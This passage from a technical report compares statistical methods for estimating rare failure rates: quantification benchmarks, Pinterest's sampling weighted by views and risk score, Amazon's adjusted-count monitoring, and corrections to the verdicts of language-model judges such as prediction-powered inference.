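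- Impartiality: an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size get the same score. AE and RAE have this property, but KLD doesn't. At a true rate of 0.1%, an estimate of 0.05% has about twice the KLD of an estimate of 0.15%.
- A fixed maximum: the worst possible score is the same whatever the true prevalence. NAE has this property. AE doesn't, because its maximum is 50 points at a prevalence of 50% and 99.9 points at 0.1%.
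- Absoluteness: an error of one percentage point counts equally at every prevalence, as it does with AE.
- Relativity: the same error counts more when the class is rarer, as it does with RAE.

No measure can have both of the last two properties, and NAE has neither. An error of one percentage point gives an NAE of 0.02 at a prevalence of 50% but 0.01 at 0.1%, so the same error counts for less when failures are rare.

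Esuli, Moreo and colleagues ranked the LeQua 2022 contestants by relative absolute error (RAE) and also published their absolute error (AE). They report in *A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022* that Sebastiani found these two measures the most satisfactory. They rejected Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD) because it treats underestimates and overestimates differently and is easily distorted by outliers.

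Schumacher and colleagues refer readers to the same study, but they chose AE and a version of KLD rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They wanted a measure that especially penalizes methods that neglect the minority class. That aim is reasonable for rare failures, and KLD is the only measure in the first table that gives different scores to estimates of zero and 0.2%.

However, KLD is infinite for an estimate of zero unless it is smoothed, so the penalty depends on the smoothing constant. The choice of constant can reverse the ranking of two estimates. With the 10⁻⁸ that Schumacher and colleagues use, an estimate of zero scores worse than one of 1.1%. With LeQua's constant for a million conversations, the KLD of the zero estimate falls from 0.0105 to 0.0066, and it scores better than the 1.1% estimate.

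Impartiality is debatable at low rates. An impartial measure assigns the same error to estimates of 0.05% and 0.15% when the true rate is 0.1%, but a developer may care more about ratios and consider an estimate of half the true rate as wrong as one of double. The absolute value of log(estimate / truth) is the same for both of those estimates. It is undefined when either rate is zero, so a developer would have to test that case separately.

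### The 2022 results

Six teams entered, and the organisers added several standard methods as baselines. The table gives each method's average RAE, with AE in percentage points in brackets. For the raw-text baselines, it uses whichever of the organisers' two text representations gave the lower RAE.

| Task | Lowest RAE | Likelihood method | Adjusted count | Classify-and-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
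| Binary, vectors | KU Leuven, 0.109 (2.4) | 0.114 (2.5) | 0.170 (3.7) | 1.084 (9.2) |
| Binary, raw text | QuaNet, 0.078 (1.3) | 0.087 (2.0) | 0.161 (3.1) | 0.412 (4.1) |
| Multiclass, vectors | DortmundAI, 0.880 (1.2) | 1.182 (2.0) | 1.421 (1.8) | 1.894 (1.4) |
| Multiclass, raw text | Oviedo, 1.231 (3.2) | 1.310 (1.6) | 1.487 (1.3) | 1.691 (1.4) |

A different system won each task, but the likelihood method of Saerens and colleagues was the most consistent baseline. The KU Leuven and DortmundAI systems were carefully tuned versions of it. QuaNet, one of the organisers' baselines, is a neural network that takes other quantifiers' estimates as part of its input.

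In the binary tasks, correcting the count clearly reduced both AE and RAE. In the multiclass task with vectors, correcting it with the likelihood method or the adjusted count gave a lower RAE than classify-and-count but a higher AE.

The Oviedo team trained its neural network to minimise RAE directly. In the multiclass task with raw text, its system had the lowest RAE, but its AE was more than twice that of the adjusted count. The organisers suggest that optimising for RAE, the official measure, may have been important to some systems' results.

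Even in the binary task, AE and RAE sometimes rank systems differently. A simplified version of Continuous Sweep, entered by a team from Leiden, had a lower AE than the adjusted count but a higher RAE. A few samples with large relative errors can cause such a reversal. For the KU Leuven system, the standard deviation of RAE across samples was two and a half times its mean, while the standard deviation of AE was smaller than its mean.

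Few of these samples resemble a deployment where failures are rare. Under uniform sampling, about 50 of the 5,000 binary test samples (1%) have a positive share below 1%, which means at most two positive reviews each. Only about five would have a chosen prevalence below 0.1%, which is less than one review in 250.

The multiclass task includes more rare classes because the shares of its 28 categories must add up to 100%. Each category has a 24% chance of a share below 1% and about a 3% chance of one below 0.1%. The best RAE was also much worse on this task, at 0.88. Estimating zero for a category gives a relative error of at most 1, so the winning system did only slightly better than that on average, although no system could estimate zero for every category at once.

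LeQua 2024 had four tasks and included test sets that the organisers describe as "affected by dataset shift". Igiraneza and colleagues tested their Precise Quantifier on two of its datasets and the 2022 binary dataset. The likelihood method had a lower absolute error than Precise Quantifier on all three, but the samples were again too small to test rates near 0.1%.

### A comparison of 24 methods

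Schumacher and colleagues tested more methods on a wider range of data, including records of credit card customers, spam emails and telescope signals. They trained the binary classifiers at six prevalences from 5% to 90% and tested them at twelve from 0% to 90%. With four ways of splitting the data and ten random draws of each combination, they tested each method 2,880 times on each dataset.

Median Sweep, Max and DyS led the binary rankings on both measures. DyS closely resembles Forman's mixture model but sorts the scores into fewer bins. Schumacher and colleagues add up the errors of both classes, so their AE has to be halved for comparison with LeQua. After halving, the average error was 5.3 percentage points for Median Sweep, 5.7 for DyS, 14 for the adjusted count and 26 for classify-and-count.

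The likelihood method's average error was 6.7 points, and it was not among the leaders in the binary tests. Calibration may explain the difference from LeQua, whose organisers calibrated the classifier specifically for this method and tuned its settings, while Schumacher and colleagues used probabilities from an untuned logistic regression in their main tests. With more than two classes, the likelihood method had the lowest average AE of any method, although errors were generally several times larger than in the binary tests.

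Tuning the classifier had little benefit for most binary methods. Igiraneza and colleagues, however, found that the error of every method they tested fell as the classifier became better at separating the classes. The two results can both be true if tuning improved the classifiers only slightly.

In the same comparison, Median Sweep did best when the prevalence changed a lot between training and testing, and a probabilistic version of the adjusted count did best when it changed little. The large-change group would include a developer who trains on equal numbers of failures and harmless conversations and deploys where 0.1% of conversations are failures. It would also include one who trains at 10% failures and tests at 50%, and the results for the group don't separate the two cases.

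Two of the twelve test prevalences, 0% and 1%, are relevant to rare failures, a much larger proportion than in LeQua's binary task, but the main rankings average over all twelve. Some datasets are also very small. In one with 1,000 items, 30% of them reserved for testing, a test set with 1% prevalence has at most three positives.

### Natural prevalence

The natural-prevalence protocol draws test samples at random from the original data instead of choosing their prevalences, so the prevalences vary only by chance. This is more realistic if deployment resembles the original data, but a method that ignores the test sample scores well.

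In LeQua's binary task, a program that always output 77% would have had an average error of about 2.1 points on natural samples of 250 reviews. On the artificial samples, the baseline that always repeats the training prevalence had an error of 32 points. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a program that always outputs zero would be exactly right on about 78% of natural samples of 250 conversations, because those samples contain no failures.

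The artificial protocol prevents this by making the prevalence unpredictable. But it draws items at random within each class, so label shift holds by construction and the classifier's FPR changes only by chance between samples. The test therefore doesn't cover systematic changes in FPR, which are one of the main risks in deployment.

### A test for rare failures

A developer could adapt the artificial protocol by spacing the prevalences evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, with zero as a separate case. Reporting the error at each prevalence would prevent good results at 1% from hiding bad ones at 0.01%. One easily interpreted measure would be the share of estimates within a factor of two of the true prevalence.

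The samples must also be large enough to contain failures. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains ten failures on average, while a random sample of 250 has a 97.5% chance of containing none. Filling these samples requires many labelled harmless conversations. If the developer draws a million from a pool of 20,000, each one appears about 50 times, and the sample reproduces the pool's FPR almost exactly. More draws from the same pool don't test whether the method works on a different set of harmless conversations.

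To measure interval coverage, the developer needs a new validation set for each repetition. Igiraneza and colleagues used one validation set of 2,500 reviews for all 6,000 samples from each LeQua dataset. With a million conversations per sample, almost all the uncertainty comes from the validation set, so if the developer reused one set, the intervals at a given prevalence would nearly all contain the true prevalence or nearly all miss it. With 1,000 independent repetitions, the developer could measure the coverage of a 95% interval to within about 1.4 percentage points.

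The last part of the test measures how often a method raises a false alarm when there are no failures. Suppose the developer investigates whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1%. The table shows the results of this rule for the classifier from the running example on a million conversations, with the TPR treated as known and negative estimates set to zero.

| Method | AE at a true rate of 0.1% | Alarms at a true rate of 0 | Alarms at a true rate of 0.2% |
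|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.10 points | 0% | 0% |
| Classify-and-count | 0.48 points | 100% | 100% |
| Adjusted count, 2,000 negatives | 0.12 points | 33% | 70% |
| Adjusted count, 20,000 negatives | 0.05 points | 6% | 94% |

A method that always answers zero has a low absolute error but never raises an alarm, while classify-and-count always raises one. The alarm rates also show how much the developer gains from having 18,000 more labelled harmless conversations.

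Some runs should deliberately violate the label shift assumption, for example by raising the share of near-misses in harmless traffic from 10% to 11% after validation. The adjusted count then gives 0.16% instead of 0.1%, and neither more test samples nor a larger validation set from the old traffic would reveal the error.

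## Pinterest's daily measurement and the cost of knowing a false-positive rate

The adjusted count needs few new labels, but it depends on error rates measured in the past. For its platform-wide figures, Pinterest instead draws a new sample each day of what its users saw and has a language model label it. Dobi and colleagues report that this system has run for more than a year across several policy areas. Its estimates depend on the language model's own false-positive rate, though not on the error rates of the classifiers that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. Measuring a small false-positive rate precisely can take more labels than measuring the prevalence directly.

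### Sampling by views and risk score

Pinterest measures prevalence as a share of views:

prevalence = views of violating items / views of all items.

A rule-breaking image with 1,000 views therefore counts as much as 1,000 such images with one view each. Meta uses the same unit for Facebook and Instagram.

As with the labelled sample behind its A/B metric, Pinterest draws each item with a probability proportional to

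weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε).

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and score affect an item's chance of being sampled. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to be sampled. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance, and items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median.

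The language model then reads the policy, looks at each sampled item and labels it 1 for a violation or 0 otherwise. Pinterest then reweights the items by their draw probabilities and adds up over all draws:

estimate = Σ (views × label / draw probability) / Σ (views / draw probability).

The division is what allows risk scores to guide the sampling without biasing the estimate. A single draw picks item j with probability p(j) and then adds views × label / p(j) to the numerator. Its expected contribution is

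Σ over j of p(j) × views(j) × label(j) / p(j) = Σ over j of views(j) × label(j),

which is the total number of violating views. The draw probabilities cancel, however good or bad the scores are, and the same happens in the denominator. (The ratio of the two sums has a slight bias, which disappears as the sample grows.) The scores affect only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

Suppose a risk score places 900 of the 1,000 failures in the running example among the top-scoring 1% of conversations, and the developer draws half of a 10,000-conversation sample from that 1%. The sample will contain about 450 failures, compared with 10 in a simple random sample. Each top-scoring draw represents two conversations and every other draw represents 198, so the estimate still averages 0.1%. Its standard error falls from 0.032 percentage points to 0.015, and a simple random sample would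 have to be between four and five times as large to match that. The gain is much smaller than the 45-fold increase in failures because most of the uncertainty now comes from the low-scoring failures. About 60% of samples contain none of them and give estimates around 0.09%, and each one drawn raises the estimate by 0.02 percentage points.

### What the weighting gains

In a year of daily runs, weighting by score as well as views multiplied the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues don't report how much the production intervals narrowed, and they keep the prevalences confidential.

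Dobi and colleagues report interval widths for a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and very uneven numbers of views. With 10,000 draws, setting γ to 1 made the intervals 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, which would have needed 3.4 times as many labels to match them. Setting γ to 2, which squares the score, narrowed them by roughly another 15%. But with γ at 4, the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, and more than 50% wider than sampling by views alone, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. Weighting scores this heavily almost never selects low-scoring items, and the few it does select dominate the estimate. They therefore recommend the smallest γ that produces enough positives.

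Pinterest watches for this problem with the effective sample size, which falls when a few draws carry most of the weight. It is a good warning sign, but it can badly misjudge precision. A planning formula in the paper treats the sample as a random sample of the effective size. In the simulation, setting γ to 1 reduced the effective size to 43% of the draws. The formula therefore predicts intervals about 50% wider than sampling without scores would give, but they were 46% narrower. Dobi and colleagues limit the formula to weights that don't vary much, yet they use it to set the required effective size for each new policy area. In their simulation, a team following that procedure would collect about eight times as many labels as it needed.

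The published label budgets also suggest how rare the violations are. For area C, Pinterest labels 10,000 items a day and can typically detect a 5% relative change from one week to the next. By the paper's formula, this requires a daily standard error of about 3.3% of the prevalence, which takes at least 900 violations in the daily sample, or 9% of it. If this is the same area C whose share of violations rose 10.8-fold, its prevalence must be at least 0.8%. The same calculation gives at least 0.2% for area A and 0.05% for area B, so only B's violations could be as rare as the failures in the running example.

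Dobi and colleagues also simulated risk scores that had become worse at separating violations from other items. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average, but the intervals widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift. The effective sample size hardly changed, which is why Pinterest also tracks the number of positives. The simulation kept the labels correct, so it doesn't cover changes in how accurately the language model labels items.

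### When to correct the language model's labels

Reweighting corrects for the sampling but not for wrong labels. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gives the adjusted count as an optional correction, although Dobi and colleagues preferred to publish the uncorrected figure and monitor the model's error rates. A later version adds that Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction when the estimated FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human ones approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect.

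Below those limits, the correction can add more error than it removes. For a labeller with a TPR of 80% and a true prevalence of 0.1%, the one-tenth limit corresponds to an FPR of about 0.009% and a measured rate of 0.089%. About one in six validation sets of 2,000 harmless items will contain at least one false positive. A single false positive gives a measured FPR of 0.05% and a corrected prevalence of 0.049%, which is about half the true rate, even though false positives make up only 10% of the measured rate.

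The uncorrected 0.089% is 11% too low because the labeller misses more failures than it wrongly adds. The one-tenth rule does not account for this, but a constant TPR lowers every day's figure by the same proportion, so relative trends are nearly unchanged. A developer also has to know the FPR to apply the rule, which is a more serious problem. By the rule of three, showing that the FPR is below 0.009% takes about 34,000 harmless items with no false positives.

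Because false positives inflate a small rate, Dobi and colleagues treat unexpected rises as suspect. Pinterest relabels the same items, and experts check the positives that most influence the estimate. But a constant false-positive rate inflates the estimate without causing a rise, and a falling one would look like a safety improvement. Checking only the positives would also never reveal violations that the model had started to miss. Unexpected falls therefore deserve the same scrutiny, including a check of items the model labelled harmless.

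### Why validation items must come from the same sampling design

Pinterest measures prevalence as a share of views, so the FPR in the correction must be the share of harmless views that go to items the model wrongly labels as violations. If the model makes more mistakes on popular or high-scoring items, an FPR measured on a set of items chosen for convenience will differ from this one.

Suppose a language model labels the weighted sample from the earlier example, in which half the conversations come from the top-scoring 1%. It wrongly flags 30% of harmless conversations in that group and 0.2% of the others. Its FPR across all traffic is 0.5%, but among the harmless conversations in the sample it is about 15%. Subtracting 15% would push the estimate far below zero. If the developer has people check a random part of the sample and divides each conversation's contribution by its draw probability,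 the measured FPR is again 0.5%. Pinterest follows this procedure and sends a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers.

Pinterest also has "golden sets" labelled by experts, which Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. The set for adult content has similar numbers of positive and negative examples. Pinterest includes rare content and edge cases in its golden sets and extends them by looking for items unlike those already there. On the adult-content set, Gemini 2.5 Pro with one of the prompts had an FPR 47.7 percentage points higher than a single non-expert reviewer, so its FPR was at least 47.7%. This figure probably reflects how difficult the examples are, since a labeller that wrongly flagged almost half of ordinary traffic would be useless for measuring rare content. The set is useful for comparing labellers and prompts,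 but an FPR measured on it shouldn't be used to adjust the count.

### How many labels an FPR takes

The variance formula from the antibody survey also gives a label budget. When failures are rare and the FPR is small, uncertainty about the FPR contributes a standard error of about √(FPR / n₀) / (TPR − FPR) to the estimated prevalence, where n₀ is the number of labelled harmless items. Solving for n₀ gives

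n₀ ≈ FPR / [(TPR − FPR)² × (standard error)²].

In the running example, achieving a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the true rate, takes about 790,000 labelled harmless conversations. If the FPR were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, it would take about 78,000, and at 0.01% about 16,000. Lowering the FPR reduces both the bias in the raw count and the number of labels needed to correct it. Dobi and colleagues write their prompts to keep the FPR low while maintaining recall, and they base the size of their validation samples on the number of negatives.

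The other two rates are easier to measure. About 280 known failures would keep the TPR's contribution to 0.003 points. The flag rate contributes another 0.01 points if the developer classifies a million conversations, or 0.003 with ten million, and the extra classification requires no human labels.

### Labelling a random sample instead

A developer who can afford hundreds of thousands of labels could also use them to measure the prevalence directly. In a random sample of n conversations, the share of failures has a variance of about prevalence / n. With the same number of labels spent on harmless conversations, the adjusted count has a variance of about FPR / [n × (TPR − FPR)²]. The adjusted count is therefore more precise only if

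FPR < prevalence × (TPR − FPR)².

Both methods count rare events among labelled items, either failures in the random sample or false positives in the validation set. The adjusted count has the advantage only when false positives are rarer than failures by a margin that depends on the TPR. With a TPR of 80% and a prevalence of 0.1%, the FPR has to be below about 0.064%, and the running classifier's FPR is almost eight times that.

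The table shows how many labels each method needs for a standard error of a tenth of the true rate. For the adjusted count, the table includes only the harmless items needed to measure the FPR.

| True prevalence | Adjusted count, FPR 0.5% | Adjusted count, FPR 0.05% | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,700 | 770 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 790,000 | 78,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 79 million | 7.8 million | 1 million |

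When the prevalence falls tenfold, the random sample has to be ten times as large and the validation set a hundred times as large. The running classifier needs fewer labels than a random sample only if the prevalence is above about 0.8%.

The FPR limit of 0.064% is generous to the adjusted count because it assumes that the TPR is already known. If the developer has to measure both error rates on one random sample of traffic, the few failures in it give an imprecise estimate of the TPR, and the limit falls to about 0.048%. Risk scores can also reduce the number of labels that direct labelling needs. If they narrowed the intervals by 46%, as in Pinterest's simulation, about 29,000 labels would give the same precision as 100,000 without them. To match that with an unweighted validation set and a known TPR, the classifier would need an FPR below about 0.019%.

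People who label content directly also produce false positives. Meta estimates prevalence by having people label sampled views. It acknowledges that their errors could affect the result, so it may have two people review the same view and a third settle disagreements. If each reviewer wrongly marked 1% of harmless views as harmful and their errors were independent, this procedure would have an FPR of about 0.03%, which is still almost a third of a true prevalence of 0.1%. The FPR would probably be higher in practice, because reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes on borderline content.

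For the rarest violations, Meta often finds too few examples for a precise estimate and publishes only an upper limit. If no violations turn up and the labels are correct, establishing a limit of 0.04% requires labeling about 7,500 random views. In the antibody section, the running classifier's upper limit was 0.44% after 4,000 labels and a million classified conversations.

### Reusing a validation set over time

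The adjusted count's main advantage is that one validation set can serve many periods. A developer who wants a standard error of 0.01 points every day would have to label about 100,000 random conversations a day, so a validation set of 790,000 harmless conversations takes fewer labels after eight days. For a monthly average of the same precision, 100,000 random labels spread over the month are enough. The validation set can't be any smaller, because its error is the same every day and doesn't average out, so it would take eight months to save labels.

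Amazon has developed a system based on this kind of reuse to measure how much customer attention goes to products with defective information. Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues describe it in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*. Each measurement cycle begins with an audit, in which people check a random sample of products to estimate the official defect rate for that date and the classifier's TPR and FPR. For the rest of the cycle, Amazon runs the classifier on the current catalogue and uses the audit's TPR and FPR to correct the result.

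The estimator is the adjusted count with each product weighted by a measure of attention, such as visits to its page. It assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same throughout the cycle and don't depend on a product's popularity. Sadinle and colleagues suggest checking the second assumption in the audit data and, if it fails, estimating separately for products with different levels of popularity. Pinterest doesn't need the second assumption because its validation items are already weighted by views.

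In simulations with audits of 500 to 2,000 products, the uncorrected rate was up to 350% too high. Combining the correction with Median Sweep kept the bias below about 6% of the true rate in the scenarios shown, and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. But the simulated classifier had the same error rates at the beginning and end of each cycle, so the simulations didn't test what happens when those rates change. Sadinle and colleagues also simulated defect rates of 1.25% to 33.75%, far above one in a thousand. Reuse reduces precision even at these higher defect rates. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 5% and equal weights, a fresh audit of the same size would be more precise than the adjusted count at any defect rate below about 8%.

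Amazon planned to start with cycles of about a month and to test at each new audit whether the error rates had changed. If the tests repeatedly found no change, it would lengthen the cycles. This rule is weak because a small audit often misses a change that matters. Suppose each audit includes 900 products without defects and the FPR rises from 5% to 7%. A test at the 5% level has only about a 43% chance of detecting the rise. If the rise is missed and the TPR is 90%, a true defect rate of 5% would be estimated as 7.2%. Smaller audits would detect fewer changes and so lead to longer cycles. It would be safer to lengthen a cycle only when the confidence interval for the change in FPR excludes any change large enough to matter.

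In the running example, even a rise in the FPR from 0.500% to 0.508% adds 0.01 points to the estimate, which is as large as the standard error that the developer needed 790,000 labels to achieve. The validation set's standard error for the FPR is as large as this rise. Even if the developer later measured the new FPR perfectly, comparing it with the old measurement would detect the change only about 17% of the time. An FPR of 0.05% would have to rise by 16% of its value to add the same 0.01 points, so a classifier with few false positives is also safer to reuse.

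Tian and colleagues at Pinterest use golden sets for two repeated checks on the language model. In the first, they rerun the same model and prompt on an old version of the set, where a change in the results points to a technical fault or an altered model. This check needs no new expert labels, but it can't detect changes in the traffic. In the second, they test the model on newly added items to see whether it handles new kinds of content. They choose those items partly because they differ from the existing ones, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that the new items are unusual. Pinterest still needs the human labels from its daily samples to find out whether the FPR in traffic has changed.

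## Correcting the verdicts of language-model judges

AI developers increasingly use a language model, called a judge, to grade a chatbot's answers. They commonly report the share of answers that the judge marks as correct, which is a form of classify-and-count. Since November 2025, several groups have proposed ways to correct this figure. They disagree about which human labels a developer should collect and how to combine them with the judge's verdicts. Most of their experiments concern common outcomes, such as which of two chatbots people prefer, so their rankings of the correction methods may not hold at a failure rate of 0.1%.

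### Dividing labels between failures and harmless items

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) correct the judge's score with the adjusted count and use Lang and Reiczigel's confidence interval. They simulated a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, at true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate tested.

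They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between the two classes. With failures as the positive class, it is

harmless items / failures ≈ (1 / flag rate − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR)).

For the running example the ratio is about 27, so a developer with 4,000 labels would use 142 on failures and 3,858 on harmless conversations. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose flag rate would be close to the prevalence. In this example the flag rate is 5.8 times the prevalence, and the best division is the one found earlier, about 23 failures and 3,977 harmless conversations. Following the rule still gives a standard error of 0.143 percentage points, barely above the 0.141 from the best division and well below the 0.20 from an even split.

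The rule needs rough values for the TPR and FPR, which Lee and colleagues suggest estimating from a pilot of about ten items per class. With an FPR of 0.5%, 95% of such pilots contain no false positives, and the rule would assign no labels to harmless items if the developer used the measured FPR of zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding the same imaginary observations as in Lang and Reiczigel's interval, which change zero in ten to one in twelve. If the judge also misses two of the ten failures, the rule assigns about 40 labels to failures, which is close to the best division.

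As the previous section showed, the developer may get a more precise estimate by using the same labels on a random sample. Lee and colleagues find that, for a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, the correction is more precise than this only if the judge's accuracy is above a threshold that depends on the true rate. The threshold is lowest, at about 85%, when the true rate is 50%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the judge has to be right 99.9% of the time on both classes. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise on that task. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

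### Prediction-powered inference

In January 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the adjusted count with prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled random sample and adjusts it using the judge:

estimate = failure rate among labelled items + λ × (flag rate among unlabelled items − flag rate among labelled items).

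If the judge flags a smaller share of the labelled items than of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably contains fewer failures than usual, so the formula raises the estimate. The constant λ determines the size of the increase.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. Both samples come from the same traffic, so the judge's errors affect its flag rate equally in both on average, and the difference in brackets averages zero. The human labels alone give an unbiased estimate, and adding a term that averages zero keeps it unbiased. This holds for any λ chosen independently of the labels.

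The value of λ does affect the variance. The original method sets λ to 1, while a later version called PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance. When there are far more unlabelled items than labelled ones, this is approximately

best λ = failure rate among flagged items − failure rate among unflagged items.

In the running example, the best λ is 13.8% − 0.02%, or about 0.14. The original λ of 1 gives far too much weight to a judge whose flags are mostly false. The resulting standard error is 2.3 times that of the human labels alone, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge than to use λ = 1.

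Chen and colleagues also derive an estimator from the efficient influence function. An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate, and the efficient one corresponds to the smallest variance achievable in large samples. For a judge that only says yes or no, the estimator reduces to

estimate = flagged share × failure rate among labelled flagged items + unflagged share × failure rate among labelled unflagged items.

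They prove that in large samples this method is equivalent to PPI++ with the best λ and at least as precise as the original method, which is more precise than the adjusted count unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with true rates from 10% to 90%, the two best methods usually gave intervals 35–55% narrower than the original method's. With a judge that was right only 60% of the time, the adjusted count's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the two best methods.

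Chen and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with human labels for a random tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals from the two best methods were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 points for the adjusted count. However, the 41 to 49 human labels per comparison would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points on their own, by the usual normal approximation, so the judges don't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed here.

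### How much labelling a judge saves

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that the number of human labels required falls by approximately R², the squared correlation between the predictions and the human labels. For a yes-or-no judge, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write this as

R² = (TPR − FPR)² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)].

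The table shows the saving for a judge with a TPR of 80%, assuming unlimited unlabelled traffic.

| True prevalence | Labels saved, FPR 0.5% | Labels saved, FPR 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 67% |
| 1% | 49% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 11% |

When the true failure rate is 0.1% and the target standard error is a tenth of that rate, using the classifier from the running example reduces the number of labels needed from 100,000 to about 89,000. The saving is small because false flags outnumber true ones by six to one, so a change in the flag rate is weak evidence of a change in the failure rate.

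### Random and enriched labels

Chen and colleagues' ranking assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the traffic. Lee and colleagues object that developers often build the labelled set in advance to study the judge's errors, so the failure rate in that set differs from the rate in later traffic. They simulated this by fixing the true rate at 50% in the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The mismatch biased prediction-powered inference but not the adjusted count.

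Fiedler shows that the two methods are closely related. If the labelled data have a different failure rate from the traffic, the prediction-powered formula is unbiased only when λ is 1 / (TPR − FPR), which makes it identical to the adjusted count. The next table compares four choices of λ for the running example. The standard errors are for 4,000 randomly chosen labels, and the last column gives the average estimate if half of the labelled items are failures.

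| Method | λ | Standard error, random labels | Estimate, 50:50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 0.050 points | 50% |
| PPI++ | 0.14 (0.83 with 50:50 labels) | 0.047 points | 17% |
| Original method | 1 | 0.114 points | 10% |
| Adjusted count | 1.26 | 0.143 points | 0.1% |

When the labelled items are a random sample from deployment, PPI++ is the most precise method and the adjusted count is the least precise. When the labelled set is split 50:50 between failures and non-failures, only the adjusted count gives the true rate. PPI++ then gives 17%, the same as averaging probabilities learned from such a set, because both methods rely on a flagged item being as likely to be a failure in deployment as in the labelled set.

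A developer can enrich the labelled sample without this bias by recording each item's chance of selection. Chen and colleagues outline an extension that divides each labelled item's correction by that chance, much as Pinterest reweights its samples. In the running example, the best plan draws about 12% of the labels from flagged conversations, which make up 0.58% of traffic. It needs about 26,000 labels to match the precision of 100,000 random ones. But only about five of the labelled failures would come from unflagged conversations, so the estimate depends heavily on those five.

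### Samples that contain no failures

The formulas for λ and the variance assume a large sample, and a few hundred labels are too few when the failure rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of containing no failures. In that case, PPI++ measures no correlation between the judge and the human labels, so it sets λ to zero and estimates a failure rate of zero. The estimated variance is also zero, so the ordinary interval is a single point. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the logit scale, where an estimate of zero has no finite value.

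The original method fails differently. About one in six samples of 300 contains neither a failure nor a flag. The correction is then zero, so the method returns the raw flag rate of 0.58%, with a 95% interval only 0.03 points wide. A single failure in the sample would not help much, since the human-labelled rate would be 0.33%, more than three times the true rate. The method is unbiased over many repetitions, but most individual estimates are far from the truth and their intervals do not reflect the error.

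Chen and colleagues didn't test this situation, because the lowest true rate in their experiments was 10%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to decide which items to label, reports that on one dataset, ULB, its intervals contained the true value far less often than intended. It cites this result as evidence that rare events are difficult to handle when the labelling budget is limited.

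*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that confidence intervals are too narrow if the same data are used both to train the predictor and to correct it. A developer with a dozen known failures might refine the judge's prompt on them and then include them in the labelled sample, which would make the judge look better at finding failures than it is.

### Reusing error rates across models

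Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each chatbot. The adjusted count promises to avoid this, because a developer can measure the judge's TPR and FPR once and apply them to every model. Fiedler studied what happens when the judge's error rates differ between models. If the developer measures them on model B and applies them to model A, the bias for A in large samples is

bias = [prevalence × (TPR on A − TPR on B) + (1 − prevalence) × (FPR on A − FPR on B)] / (TPR on B − FPR on B).

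The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Dividing by J amplifies any mismatch in error rates, so at a J of 0.2 the bias is five times the weighted difference between them.

Fiedler demonstrated the problem on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges then classified each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, by whether it led to the right answer. The positive class here is a correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 was right 71.8% of the time, a difference of 4.8 points.

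One of the judges, Mistral Large, marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the 95% interval for Gemma included zero. The table shows Gemma's lead as estimated from this judge's verdicts.

| Method | Gemma 3's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Adjusted count, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
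| Adjusted count, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

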